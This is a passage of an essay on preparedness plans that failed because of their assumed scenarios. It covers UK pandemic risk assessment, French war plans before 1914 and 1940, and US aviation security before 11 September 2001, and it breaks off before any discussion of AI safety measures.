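# Preparedness plans that failed on the scenario they assumed, and what they imply for AI safety measures

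## How a plan comes to rest on one scenario

Before September 2001, airlines in the United States trained their crews to accommodate hijackers' demands, land the aircraft safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. The training made sense only if hijackers wanted something a negotiator could give them, and the men who seized four airliners on 11 September did not.

Such training is one part of a preparedness regime, meaning the plans, rules, equipment, training and tests that an institution keeps ready for a kind of disaster. Armies keep such regimes for invasion, banks for market losses, nuclear regulators for earthquakes and floods, and health ministries for epidemics. Developers of advanced AI systems have begun to write them for the misuse of their models. Each regime has a founding scenario, the course of events that planners designed it to meet. Each founding scenario includes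 scenario assumptions, which must be true of the event, the adversary or the responders for the plan to work. For US airlines, the founding scenario was a hostage-taking with negotiable demands. According to the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, these demands were most often for asylum or the release of prisoners. One scenario assumption was that the hijacker did not mean to die.

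Planners can hardly work without a scenario. A hospital manager told only to "be ready for floods" does not know how much generator fuel to buy. The river flooding scenario in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. From those durations, the manager can work out how much fuel to buy, a regulator can set a standard for back-up power, and the emergency services can plan an exercise. Training depends on the scenario most of all, because a crew with seconds to act needs one drilled response, and a drill has to be for a specific kind of disaster.

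### From a list of risks to a stockpile

The United Kingdom has published its method in some detail. Officials begin by listing the accidents, natural events and attacks that experts inside and outside government think could reasonably happen in the next few years and do serious harm. In an older edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, the list came to about 80 types of event. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, was published in July 2026 as the public version of a confidential assessment and has 95 entries.

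For each entry, officials then write a single scenario as the basis for plans. In the UK this is called the reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning a severe but plausible version of the risk. Officials consider the forms the event could take, discard the highly unlikely extremes and keep the worst of what is left. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, lists among the criteria that the scenario must pass a threshold of likelihood and be sufficiently informative and representative of the consequences. Once officials accept that one scenario can represent a whole family of events, as they did when they let influenza stand for all pandemics, they have no reason to write another.

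Departments agree on the scenario before they score it, according to an internal note on method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public. The Cabinet Office then sends them a spreadsheet to fill in with the scenario's likelihood and impacts. The UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025) follows the same order, with a score from 1 to 5 on each scale. In the 2026 register, a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means a chance above 25%. These chances cover five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The impact score is based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, which range from human welfare to the environment. The score therefore applies only to the chosen scenario, not to the risk as a whole, which could take other forms.

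A briefing that a new UK health secretary received in 2018 paired the chance of any influenza pandemic with the death toll of an unusually severe one. As Hallett quotes it, the chance of an influenza pandemic in any year was 3%, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the impact of the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Over five years, a yearly chance of 3% comes to 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which would score a 4 on today's scale. But that is the chance of a pandemic of any severity, and each of the three killed far fewer than 750,000 people in the UK. Hallett's table of past outbreaks puts UK deaths at 228,000 in the pandemic that began in 1918, roughly 5,000 in that of 1957 and 37,500 in that of 1968. A hurried minister could take the briefing's two figures for a description of one event. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu, had already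 been uneasy that people would read the reasonable worst case as a prediction.

Officials then turn the impacts into planning assumptions, which they use to work out what capabilities the country needs to buy. Canada surveys experts on a list of capabilities for each risk scenario. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* divides each capability into capacity, which is how far the country can deliver it "to meet the expected need", and competency, which is the skills and knowledge behind it. The United States works with 32 core capabilities, and a yearly report on them guides programme priorities and resources, according to the OECD's *Country case study United States*. Because the expected need is based on the scenario, the scenario affects what gets funded. If the scenario is wrong, a country can meet the expected need in full and still lack the capabilities it needs.

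Exercises inherit the scenario in the same way. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* recounts that planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, once had an idea for an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They put it aside early because it seemed too unrealistic and too much of a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. An institution's marks in exercises and audits then measure how well it does what the scenario calls for, so a high mark is good evidence about execution but almost no evidence about the scenario. By this stage the people who manage the warehouse or run the drill no longer need to think about the scenario, which is efficient but can also let an error made at the start carry through to everything that follows.

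### Four kinds of failure

The 9/11 Commission grouped the failures it found under imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Those categories help show which function of government broke down. To judge a scenario, it is more useful to ask how the planners had treated the event that eventually happened. There are four possible answers.

1. Nobody considered the event.
2. Planners considered the event and set it aside as unlikely.
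3. Planners prepared for the right event at too small a size.
4. Planners had the right scenario, and the institution did not carry out the plan.

Events that nobody considered are rarer than they look afterwards. Hallett rejected the claim, made by several witnesses to the Covid-19 inquiry, that the pandemic had been a "black swan", a catastrophe beyond reasonable contemplation. The world had recently seen outbreaks of SARS and MERS, two other coronavirus diseases, and two of her expert witnesses held that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form. Planners more often overlook combinations of emergencies. The UK assessments before 2020 dealt essentially with one emergency at a time, and in July 2019 Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that the method did not capture well enough how one risk can set off or amplify another. Whether a scenario appears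 to have been considered also depends on whose documents one reads. A presidential commission under Vice President Al Gore reported on US aviation security in 1997 and did not mention suicide hijacking. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* records that the security office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was considering the possibility by March 1998.

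In August 1999 the FAA's analysts named a suicide hijacking among the operations that al Qaeda might attempt, but set it aside as unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue" through which to free prisoners. Low probability is often a good reason to leave an event out of a plan, but this estimate relied on the plan's own assumption that hijackers would want to negotiate, which a suicide hijacking contradicts. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the UK's risk assessment in 2021 and advised against setting priorities mainly by likelihood, since it is hard to assess with confidence across all risks, and Hallett agreed.

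A plan can also fail by including the right event but underestimating its size. The UK's 2019 assessment listed a new infectious disease other than influenza, but put the deaths at 200. By June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19 was above 225,000. A nuclear plant's licence requires it to withstand a set of events of specified magnitudes, called the design basis, so the assumed sizes are built into the plant. Underestimating an event is hard to separate from leaving one out, because choosing one size means setting aside the larger ones.

 

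An institution that fails to carry out a sound plan has a different problem. In 2001 the FAA had a list of people whom airlines were not to carry, which was a sensible precaution against known terrorists. It held 12 names, while the State Department's list of known and suspected terrorists held some 60,000, including two of the 19 hijackers. The assumption behind the no-fly list was correct, but the two hijackers' names were never added to it.

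Only the first three entries on the list are failures of assumption. The test is whether the plan would have worked if everyone had done exactly what it required. The no-fly list was a failure of execution, since with the right names on it, it might have kept two hijackers off their flight. But crews who followed their training perfectly would still have given up the cockpit, and the 9/11 Commission thought that under that training even a hardened cockpit door would have made little difference. More drills and money repair bad execution, but when the assumption is false, they make people better at the wrong response. The same categories apply to the regimes that failed in war, banking, nuclear power and public health between 1914 and 2020. Each entry is a decision, so a single disaster can have several entries, as the attacks of 2001 do.

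### When an assumption counts as unexamined

Whether an assumption was examined is a separate question from whether it was false, because people can check one carefully and still get it wrong, or be right without checking. An assumption counts as unexamined unless someone had the task, the data and the incentive to test it. Writing it down does not count as examining it. FAA officials were quite open about theirs, and one told the 9/11 Commission that "suicide wasn't in the game plan" of hijackers.

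A method for considering other scenarios can exist without anyone being assigned to use it. After Pearl Harbor, US intelligence agencies spent decades developing ways to forestall a surprise attack. Analysts would think through how an enemy might launch one, identify the telltale signs, collect intelligence on those signs, and adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The Counterterrorist Center, the intelligence unit responsible for warning of terrorist attacks, did not apply this method to aircraft as weapons. Nor did it set up a red team, people assigned to attack or dispute a plan from the outside. The 9/11 Commission believed that such an analysis would soon have shown that the plotters' greatest need was a suicide operative able to fly a large jet, and so what to watch for. In the UK, no outside body reviewed the national risk assessment until January 2021, when the Cabinet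 Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to do it.

Planners can lack data that someone else holds. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo urging a closer look at flight schools and possible terrorists among their students. The FAA learned of the memo well after the September 11 attacks.

Incentives are harder to see from outside. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the department that owns a risk also assesses its likelihood and impact. That department knows the most about the risk, but it may also have to fund the preparation that a higher score calls for. The FAA had a mandate both to regulate civil aviation and to promote it, and airlines pressed it to keep security cheap and passengers moving. Years without an incident further weaken the incentive to prepare. Many people in US aviation took a decade without a domestic hijacking or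 bombing as confirmation that the system worked, although the record would have been the same if nobody had seriously attempted an attack.

### The limits of planning

Planners can reasonably say that no institution can plan for everything. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the UK assessments, told the Covid-19 inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for every possible event. She said the system was meant to identify capabilities through good risk assessment and then adapt them quickly. In her account, multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and her unit "did not realistically have the capacity". Two of the inquiry's experts on infectious disease, Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, thought it unreasonable to expect full preparation for an epidemic of that size from an unknown pathogen. Hallett accepted this, and added that a false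 alarm can do damage out of proportion to the disease.

Warnings are also harder to pick out before a disaster than afterward, when investigators know which ones mattered. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of reported threats, probably hundreds of thousands.

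Hammond's objection is strong against writing a separate plan for every disease, but weaker against Hallett's request for a range of scenarios, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case, that represents the different forms a risk can take. Writing one more scenario takes little work, but acting on it is expensive, so elected governments have to choose which scenarios to act on.

The UK has since made its plans depend somewhat less on the cause of an emergency. It prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the disruption of essential services, and keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for them. But planners still have to decide how large a stockpile should be. The 2026 scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen assumes that half the population falls ill, with the caution that the share could be higher or lower.

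## French war plans before 1914 and before 1940

After Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1870 and 1871, the French general staff drew up seventeen numbered plans over four decades for another war with Germany. *Pre-war Military Planning (France)* (Cosson, 2014) describes the first twelve, from the 1870s and 1880s, as defensive. From about 1890 the planners could count on more conscripts and an alliance with Russia, and they kept a large force in the centre, the *masse de manœuvre*, to counterattack whatever the Germans did. Plan XVI, of 1909, still relied on that reserve. Under Plan XVII, with which France went to war in August 1914, the commander meant to attack with all his forces.

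### The doctrine of attack

The French army became aggressive only gradually after its defeat in 1870. It first copied the German system of conscription and staff training, and by the 1880s new fortifications had secured the eastern border. Officers then recovered their confidence, and by 1900, in Cosson's account, they regarded 1870 as an accidental break in a centuries-old tradition and took their models from the campaigns of Napoleon and the Prussians. The 75-millimetre field gun of 1897, which could fire fifteen rounds a minute, was their first clear advantage over the Germans. Cosson thinks it also gave the infantry "a sort of permit to insane boldness". Between 1906 and 1911 much of the high command came round to the *offensive à outrance*, attack pressed to the limit. Its best-known advocate, Colonel Louis de Grandmaison, wanted to drill conscripts until the rush forward with the bayonet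 became automatic.

Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, argued that French officers favoured attack partly because it protected the kind of army they wanted. The argument, as summarised in a reader's notes on the blog Knowledge Should Be Free (2021), is that republican politicians feared a coup by royalist or Bonapartist officers and wanted shorter military service. Everyone involved agreed that only disciplined, professional troops could carry out an offensive and that a short-service army could only defend. Officers could therefore justify keeping conscripts longer by showing that France had to attack.

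The quarrel became much worse after the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted an innocent Jewish officer of treason. A new war minister, Louis André, chose commanders for their politics, cut compulsory service to two years and gave reservists a larger part in the war plans. Grandmaison's circle answered with a doctrine that relied little on reservists. Joseph Joffre, who took command of the army in 1911, got three-year service restored in 1913.

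French politics cannot be the whole explanation, because the same belief in the offensive took hold in countries with quite different politics. Van Evera (1984) pointed out in *The Cult of the Offensive* that every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. British generals still preferred the attack after facing entrenched Boer riflemen in South Africa. Joffre used almost the same name for the belief in his memoirs, where he wrote of a somewhat unreasoned *culte de l'offensive*. Snyder attributed the spread to armies copying other armies they respected and reading the same few books.

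Some of the arguments were bad even if one accepted their assumptions. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, offered what he called a mathematical proof that better firearms favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fires ten times a minute, the difference is 10,000.

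But the attackers still fire only two shots for each one the defenders fire, and the result depends on how many hit. Suppose that a man walking across open ground is ten times as easy to hit as a man in a trench. Let r be the number of shots each man fires in a minute, and p the chance that a shot hits someone in the trench. The 2,000 attackers then lose 1,000 × r × 10p men a minute and the 1,000 defenders lose 2,000 × r × p, so the attackers lose men five times as fast. Faster fire increases the attackers' losses, because they take as long as before to cross the field.

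### What the Boer and Russo-Japanese wars showed

Evidence against Foch's view was available. Defenders had used trenches and rapid rifle fire to great effect in the Boer War of 1899–1902 and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Van Evera adds the American Civil War and the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, and argues that Europeans largely overlooked the lessons of all four wars.

The evidence was less clear than that, however. Japanese infantry attacked entrenched Russians in Manchuria and won, at great cost. The reader who summarised Snyder's article for Knowledge Should Be Free objects that the war, if anything, showed that only massed infantry could defeat an entrenched enemy. Blanning and Strachan (2000) write in *Military Modernization 1789-1918* that Europe's main armies had hardly fought one another since 1871, and that their colonial opponents were so much worse armed that officers could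 not easily tell which lessons applied at home. This is a fair excuse for most colonial campaigns, but a weak one for South Africa, where the Boers had modern rifles.

An officer could also accept that defenders had the advantage and still conclude that attackers should try harder. Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the German general staff, drew this conclusion from the fighting in Manchuria. French officers disagreed more than the slogans suggest. StrategyPage's *Planning for "The Day"* counts Foch himself, along with Colonel Philippe Pétain, among the commanders who understood that an attack needed firepower as well as spirit. The army's yearly manoeuvres might have settled the disagreement, but Cosson finds that the officers who ran them paid little attention to the effect of the defenders' fire.

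### Plan XVII and August 1914

Plan XVII was a plan for mobilising the French armies and assembling them near the frontier, not the blind charge into Lorraine that popular accounts often describe. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914*, which draws on the papers of General de Castelnau, stresses that the plan did not cover how the armies would then fight. Kiesling's *Strategic Thinking* (2010) lists three directions in which Joffre could advance from there: northern Lorraine, southern Lorraine, or Neufchâteau in Belgium. He would choose ten or eleven days after mobilisation, once he could see what the Germans were doing. The deployment left most of the Belgian frontier open.

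In *Pyrrhic Victory* (2005), a history of French strategy in the First World War, Robert Doughty treats Joffre's plan as sensible. Joffre thought the Germans would most likely come through Belgium, and that the deeper they went, the more vulnerable they would make their centre, where he intended to strike. In February 1912 he asked for permission to enter Belgium first, but the prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, refused because the move might push Belgium towards Germany and keep Britain neutral. Joffre also needed the Russians to attack from the east at once, and he could hardly expect them to do so alone. On this reading, alliances and geography are enough to explain the plan, without a cult of the offensive.

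The two accounts are partly compatible because they concern different decisions. Van Evera's quotations show what officers believed about infantry crossing a field under fire, while Doughty's evidence is about where to send whole armies. Kiesling makes the same distinction. But the accounts conflict over how carefully Joffre had studied the German plan, and on this point the evidence is against him.

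In 1911 Joffre's predecessor, Victor Michel, predicted a deep German advance through Belgium. The active army was too small to cover the whole frontier, so Michel proposed combining active and reserve regiments in double-sized units. The council of senior generals unanimously rejected the idea. One general called Michel a "looney" and said there was "nothing to consider". The war minister then removed Michel. Joffre later listed serious technical problems with mixing the troops, but Kiesling finds little reasoned argument in the council's objections.

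Joffre's plan assumed that the Germans would keep their reservists out of the main attack, and so would not have enough men to be strong in Lorraine, in the centre and west of the river Meuse all at once. In April 1914 French intelligence acquired German documents that described the use of reserve troops alongside active ones, but Joffre did not change the plan. On 31 July Charles Lanrezac, who commanded the Fifth Army on the left, wrote to warn Joffre that the army would be exposed if the Germans crossed the Meuse. Lanrezac got no reply and concluded that Joffre was keeping a better plan secret.

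Kiesling argues that Joffre could consider only the German moves that he had the troops to counter. Stewart (1967), in *Lanrezac, Joffre, and Plan XVII*, was harsher. He admired Joffre's will but held his "blindness and strategic inadequacy" largely responsible for France's losses in the opening battles.

On 8 August, Joffre revealed that he would feint in Alsace and Lorraine and strike the main blow in the centre with the Third and Fourth Armies. The German centre was far stronger than he had expected. The French official history, *Les Armées françaises dans la Grande Guerre*, puts French casualties in August at 206,515. Jean-Michel Steg's *Le Jour le plus meurtrier de l'histoire de France* (2013) covers 22 August alone, when about 27,000 French soldiers died, many of them in the Belgian Ardennes.

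Joffre blamed commanders who had not understood the new doctrine, which would make the defeat a failure of execution. But better execution would not have weakened the German centre or produced the heavy guns the army lacked. Joffre had pressed for howitzers since 1910. When parliament paid for 220, the artillery branch cut the order to 36. Joffre nevertheless gave the council a favourable report on the artillery in January 1914, and later defended this as necessary for morale.

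Joffre could still reverse his choice of direction. He moved troops by rail from his right to his left, and in September the French and British stopped the Germans on the Marne. Schlieffen's war games had shown that a French commander might move troops this way.

### What the Maginot Line was for

About 1.4 million French soldiers died in the First World War, and the generals who planned for the next war wanted to use men sparingly. From 1930 France built the Maginot Line, a belt of concrete forts, obstacles and prepared fields of fire along the German border. The forts let fewer men hold that front, so the army could send more of its strength to the Belgian border, where it expected the attack. They were also meant to shield the industry of Alsace and Lorraine, and to protect the country from a sudden attack during the weeks it needed to mobilise. Above all, they were meant to push the Germans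 towards Belgium, where the French could meet them before they reached French soil. French commanders therefore wanted the line so that they could advance elsewhere, contrary to the common belief that they meant to sit behind it.

The main fortifications ended near Longwy, on the Luxembourg frontier. Planners had reasons not to extend them to the sea. Belgium was an ally until 1936, and a wall along its border would have looked like a decision to abandon it. The ground in Flanders was wet, and French industrial towns stood on the frontier.

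The Ardennes, an area of wooded hills and narrow roads with the Meuse behind it, lay between the Line and the Belgian plain. According to Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018), the French gave this sector the lowest priority because they considered the forest "impenetrable". Pétain, by then a marshal and war minister, had called it that before a Senate committee in 1934, but only on the condition that the army made special arrangements there. He added that if an enemy entered the forest, French troops could catch them as they came out.

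French officers thought the Germans could cross the Ardennes, but their plan assumed the attack would be slow. They expected an attacker to bring up heavy artillery and shells before forcing the Meuse, as he would have done in 1918, and thought this would take well over a week. By then French reserves would have arrived.

### The exercise of 1938

In May and June 1938, the French general André-Gaston Prételat, who was to command the Second Army around Sedan in wartime, tested this assumption in a map exercise on a German armoured attack through the Ardennes. In his scenario, German aircraft cut the railways, delaying French reserves and supplies, and the defenders had no air support. His front collapsed quickly. The exercise had the Germans across the Meuse 60 hours after the start, and according to Kiesling, the real advance in 1940 was only three hours faster. The comparison fits the Germans'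 arrival at the river better than their crossing, since their infantry crossed at Sedan on the afternoon of 13 May, the fourth day of the campaign. Prételat's estimate was still far closer than his superiors'.

His report to Paris ended with a modest list: one more infantry division, artillery ammunition, medical units and a gas decontamination company. He did not openly ask whether the army's whole deployment was wrong, though he noted that French aircraft could do little against German transport columns, and the speed of the German advance was underlined in red. Critics accused him of pessimism. In December 1938 he pointed out weaknesses in the fortifications of the north-east, and by April 1939 he had planned improvements. Work had scarcely begun when war broke out that September.

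Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament who sat on its army committee, toured the Ardennes front in March 1940 and was shocked by the defences at Sedan. He reported to the war minister and to Maurice Gamelin, the supreme commander, that the army relied too much on the woods, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*. André Corap, whose Ninth Army held the Meuse west of Sedan, also tried to draw attention to his sector's problems.

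Charles Huntziger, who had taken over the Second Army, was less worried. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan*, when he heard in October 1939 how the Germans had beaten Poland, he remarked, "Poland is Poland". Prételat was assigned to examine the assumption and had enough data to show that it was doubtful. But no one above him had an incentive to accept the result, because that meant diverting divisions that the army intended to use in Belgium.

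### The advance into Belgium

In November 1939 Gamelin adopted the Dyle plan, under which Allied troops would rush forward as soon as the Germans invaded Belgium and hold a line from Antwerp along the river Dyle to Namur. According to Intersec (2024), the force initially consisted of ten French and five British divisions. In March 1940 Gamelin raised it to thirty divisions, including his best mechanised units, because he also wanted to defend the Netherlands. The Seventh Army, until then in reserve near Reims, would race to Breda, on the far left of the Allied front, and join up with the Dutch.

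Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, had objected in December. He wrote that a German attack in the north might be a diversion, and that if the main blow then fell in the centre, between the Meuse and the Moselle, he would lack the means to stop it.

Gamelin expected the Germans to repeat the Schlieffen Plan of 1914, with their main effort in northern Belgium. For several months he was roughly right, because the first German plans, of October 1939, put the main weight there. On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft came down in Belgium with an officer carrying parts of those plans. But Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of the army group that faced the Ardennes, had been arguing since the autumn for a main thrust through his own sector. After war games in February and a meeting between Manstein and Hitler, the army high command issued a new plan on 24 February. Seven panzer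 divisions would go through the Ardennes, cross the Meuse and drive for the Channel behind the Allied armies. A few weeks later, Gamelin committed his reserve to the opposite end of the front.

The Germans attacked on 10 May, and by 15 May Heinz Guderian's panzer corps had advanced from the frontier and broken through at Sedan (Rothbrust, 1988, *The Cut of the Scythe*). French pilots saw long columns of vehicles in the forest at night, but their commanders were slow to believe that this was the main attack. *The Sedan sector in detail* (Weapons and Warfare) attributes such lapses to armies' tendency to filter intelligence to fit what they already think. The German high command did the same in 1944, when it took weeks to accept that Normandy was the real site of the Allied invasion.

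On 16 May 1940 Winston Churchill flew to Paris and asked Gamelin where the strategic reserve was. By Churchill's account, Gamelin answered that there was none.

The Maginot Line largely held where the Germans attacked it. They took the small fort of La Ferté, at the line's exposed western end, on 19 May, and the entire garrison died. None of the large artillery forts fell before the armistice in June.

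### Whether the generals prepared for the last war

Before 1914, the French overcorrected for their own last defeat. They would have done better to prepare for something like the war in Manchuria, the most recent between large modern armies. The saying that generals prepare for the last war, often used to explain the defeats of both 1914 and 1940, therefore fits 1914 badly.

The saying that generals prepare for the last war fits 1940 somewhat better. French planners based the route they expected the Germans to take on 1914, and the pace they expected at the river on 1918. But Prételat had seen the problem before the war, and the German staff's first plan also looked rather like 1914. The saying also gives planners nothing to check, because some of the last war's lessons still hold and their age doesn't show which ones.

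Historians disagree about the underlying cause of the French defeat. Doughty, in *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985), blames the army's doctrine of the "methodical battle". French officers had learned from the fighting of 1918 to advance by stages behind massed artillery, with senior commanders controlling each step. Troops trained this way could not react to a fast enemy. At Sedan, commanders ordered a counterattack on the evening of 13 May 1940, but it started only the next morning, after German tanks had begun to cross the Meuse.

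Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) begins its explanation of the army's defensive doctrine with the politics of conscription. In 1928 parliament reduced service to one year, and French officers were convinced that one-year conscripts could only defend. Officers in other armies disagreed, so Kier attributes the conviction to the culture of the French officer corps. Snyder found the same premise among French officers before 1914, when they used it to argue for longer service. After they lost that argument, it led them to the defensive doctrine. *The Military*, an encyclopedia article, traces the politicians' side of the dispute to their fear that their opponents could control a powerful army after the next election.

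In *Strange Victory* (2000), Ernest May doubts that doctrine or equipment decided the 1940 campaign. The Allies had more tanks than the Germans, and many of them were better. Before the war, Time's *Good Grey General* called Gamelin's army, by almost unanimous acclaim, "the world's finest military machine", so French confidence had some basis. In May's view, the Allies lost because their leaders did not seriously consider that the Germans might do something other than what they expected.

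The fighting in Belgium supports him. Around Gembloux, where the Germans came roughly as the French had expected, French infantry and artillery used their slow methods and stopped a panzer corps on 14 and 15 May. But Doughty's point still explains why a wrong guess about the route did so much damage. An army that could react in hours might have recovered, as Joffre did in 1914, when he had weeks to respond and troops to move.

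### An enemy who could see the defence

Fortifying a border changes where an enemy attacks, whereas reinforcing a building does not change where the next earthquake happens. After France fortified its eastern border, Schlieffen concluded by 1897 that a German attack would have to go through Belgium, because the ground around Alsace and Lorraine was too narrow and too easy to defend. In the 1930s French planners counted on the same reaction. They built the Maginot Line partly to divert a German attack into Belgium, where they planned to meet it.

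French planners had considered how the Germans would respond to the Maginot Line, but not how they would respond to an Allied army that was sure to rush north as soon as Germany invaded Belgium. German planners did consider this. In May's account of their war games that winter, Ulrich Liss, the head of intelligence for the western armies, played the French commander as slow to see where the main attack was. When the campaign began, the German attack in the north matched what Gamelin expected.

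Some German generals thought they had spotted massive fortifications at Sedan, but Guderian's adviser Stiotta showed that these were building sites with bunkers less than half finished.

The French thought an attack through the Ardennes was unlikely, so they defended the sector lightly, which made it a good place to attack and helped make their estimate wrong. They could not have hidden a line of forts from German reconnaissance aircraft. A reserve near Reims with no fixed destination, which France had until March 1940, would have been much harder for the Germans to plan around.

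## Aviation security and the hijacker who negotiates, to 2001

Officials who planned for hijackings had scores of cases to plan from, while French generals had only a few wars. Garvey (2003), a former head of the FAA, reviewed the hijacking record in *Statement of Jane Garvey to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*. In the 1960s and 1970s, hijackers diverted one US airliner after another to Cuba. After two very violent hijackings in 1972, passengers had to pass through metal detectors and put their hand luggage through X-ray machines. Domestic hijackings never returned to their earlier level.

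In the 1980s the danger moved abroad. Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shiite group, hijacked TWA flight 847 out of Athens in 1985 and held the passengers and crew in Beirut during a three-week crisis. In response, the US government gave its air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers, a mainly overseas mission. Like the men who hijacked planes to Cuba, these hijackers wanted either transport or hostages to bargain with.

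In December 1988 a bomb hidden in a radio-cassette player destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The suitcase holding it had come from a connecting flight, and its owner was not on board. A presidential commission followed, and in 1990 Congress directed the FAA to use machines that detect explosives in luggage. The FAA ranked bombs as a greater threat than hijackers because bombs had killed far more people.

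Hijackers and bombers called for different defences, but planners expected both to want to live. The hijacker needed the aircraft to land to collect what he had bargained for, and the bomber would be somewhere else when the bomb in his suitcase exploded. An American case contradicted this expectation in 1987, when a recently dismissed airline employee used his credentials to avoid screening, boarded PSA flight 1771, killed his former supervisor and caused the aircraft to crash. Officials responded by tightening control of credentials and of access to restricted areas, which addressed how he had got on board, but crews were still trained to handle a hijacker who wanted to land.

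### The Common Strategy

The FAA developed the Common Strategy with the airlines and the FBI to train crews to accommodate hijackers. An FAA official dated the approach to the early 1980s, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights*. Crews were to land quickly, keep in touch with the authorities and stall, but not to negotiate with the hijackers or try to overpower them. They also learned to dissuade passengers from doing anything "heroic".

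The advice was based on past hijackers, who had made demands and so had a reason to keep their hostages alive. A fight in the cabin could kill everyone. Once the aircraft was on the ground, the police could take their time. The FAA also argued from statistics that the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully.

The statistic is weaker evidence than it looks. A hijacking can last for days only if the hijackers are willing to wait, so most of the long ones involved hijackers who wanted to bargain. The record showed that waiting worked with them, but not whether it would work with hijackers who wanted to use the aircraft as a weapon. The advice was still sensible for the hijackings that had happened.

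### The layers on 11 September 2001

The FAA relied on several layers of security so that if one failed, the others could still stop an attack. The four that mattered to the 2001 plot were intelligence, the screening of passenger records before boarding, the checkpoint, and security on the aircraft. If four layers each independently stopped half of all attackers, only one attacker in sixteen would get through. But officials had designed all four to stop much the same kind of attacker, so a different kind could pass every layer for the same reason.

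The FAA depended on other agencies for intelligence. Its unit of about 40 people studied what the FBI, the CIA and the State Department sent, and the FAA ordered new measures when a threat was specific and credible. Officials therefore had to assume that the other agencies would recognise when their intelligence concerned aviation. Cathal Flynn, who ran the FAA's security division from 1993 to 2000, testified at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004) that the FBI had told him not to worry, because it would tell him if there was a threat. He said he kept asking for more until he feared he was making its officials angry.

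The no-fly list depended on the same arrangement. The 9/11 Commission's staff first put it at fewer than 20 names, and the final report put it at 12. Claudio Manno, who headed FAA intelligence in 2001, testified that a name went on the list only if intelligence reports tied that person to a specific and credible threat to aviation. The agency that held the report also had to agree to declassify the name. A suspected terrorist whom nobody had linked to aircraft could therefore fly. Manno added that airlines could not have handled the State Department's full list, but John Lehman, one of the commissioners, replied that they had no trouble with their lists of frequent flyers. The list was a sound precaution, but the rule for adding names rested on the false assumption that anyone planning to attack an aircraft would already have shown an interest in it.

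Airlines set checkpoint metal detectors to find objects with at least as much metal as a .22-calibre handgun. Passengers could carry knives with blades under four inches. The 9/11 Commission's *Adaptation* lists the FAA's reasons: officials did not consider such knives menacing, most local laws allowed them, and detectors sensitive enough to find them would have gone off constantly. A proposal to ban all knives had failed in 1993, partly because false alarms would have lengthened queues. Garvey reminded the commissioners that airlines handed out knives with meals.

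The FAA advised crews to give way to hijackers, so a hijacker needed only a weapon good enough to threaten someone with. This advice made small knives more dangerous, minor as they look next to a gun or a bomb, and the FAA's checkpoint rules did not account for that.

Some of the screening on 11 September was also poor. At Dulles airport, two of the five hijackers of American Airlines flight 77 set off both metal detectors. Screeners checked them with a hand-held detector and let them through without finding out what had caused the alarm. An expert who watched the video for the 9/11 Commission (2004) called the screening "marginal at best". Better screening would probably have changed little, because the Commission's staff thought that several hijackers carried permitted knives, which screeners would have had to hand back.

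Once on board, the hijackers met almost no resistance. FAA rules required cockpit doors that people could get through easily in an emergency. Crews were also required to keep the doors locked in flight, but did not always do so. American Airlines flight attendants carried keys, while United kept its keys in the cabin. When reinforced doors were discussed in early 2001, the head of the pilots' association's security committee objected that he would open even a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. His objection made sense as long as opening the door led to a landing. There were 33 air marshals, and they flew on domestic routes only on their way to or from international flights.

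The procedure for military help also assumed a hijacker who would negotiate. FAA headquarters was to ask the Pentagon for an escort, which the defence secretary's office had to approve. The fighters would then follow five miles behind the hijacked aircraft and watch where it went. On 11 September, controllers in Boston bypassed this chain of approval and called the regional air defence centre directly. Their call gave the military nine minutes' notice before the first crash, more than it had for any of the other three.

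### Selected, and allowed to board

Prescreening is the clearest example, because it did pick out several of the hijackers. CAPPS, the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System, scored passengers on factors such as how they had made their reservations and where they were going. It marked those who might be a risk as "selectees", along with some passengers chosen at random. Before the system was computerised in the late 1990s, selectees went through a closer search at the checkpoint. The FAA dropped that search because of concerns about discrimination and delays, and because officials believed the checkpoints were working. By 2001 an airline only had to scan a selectee's checked bags for explosives or hold them until he had boarded.

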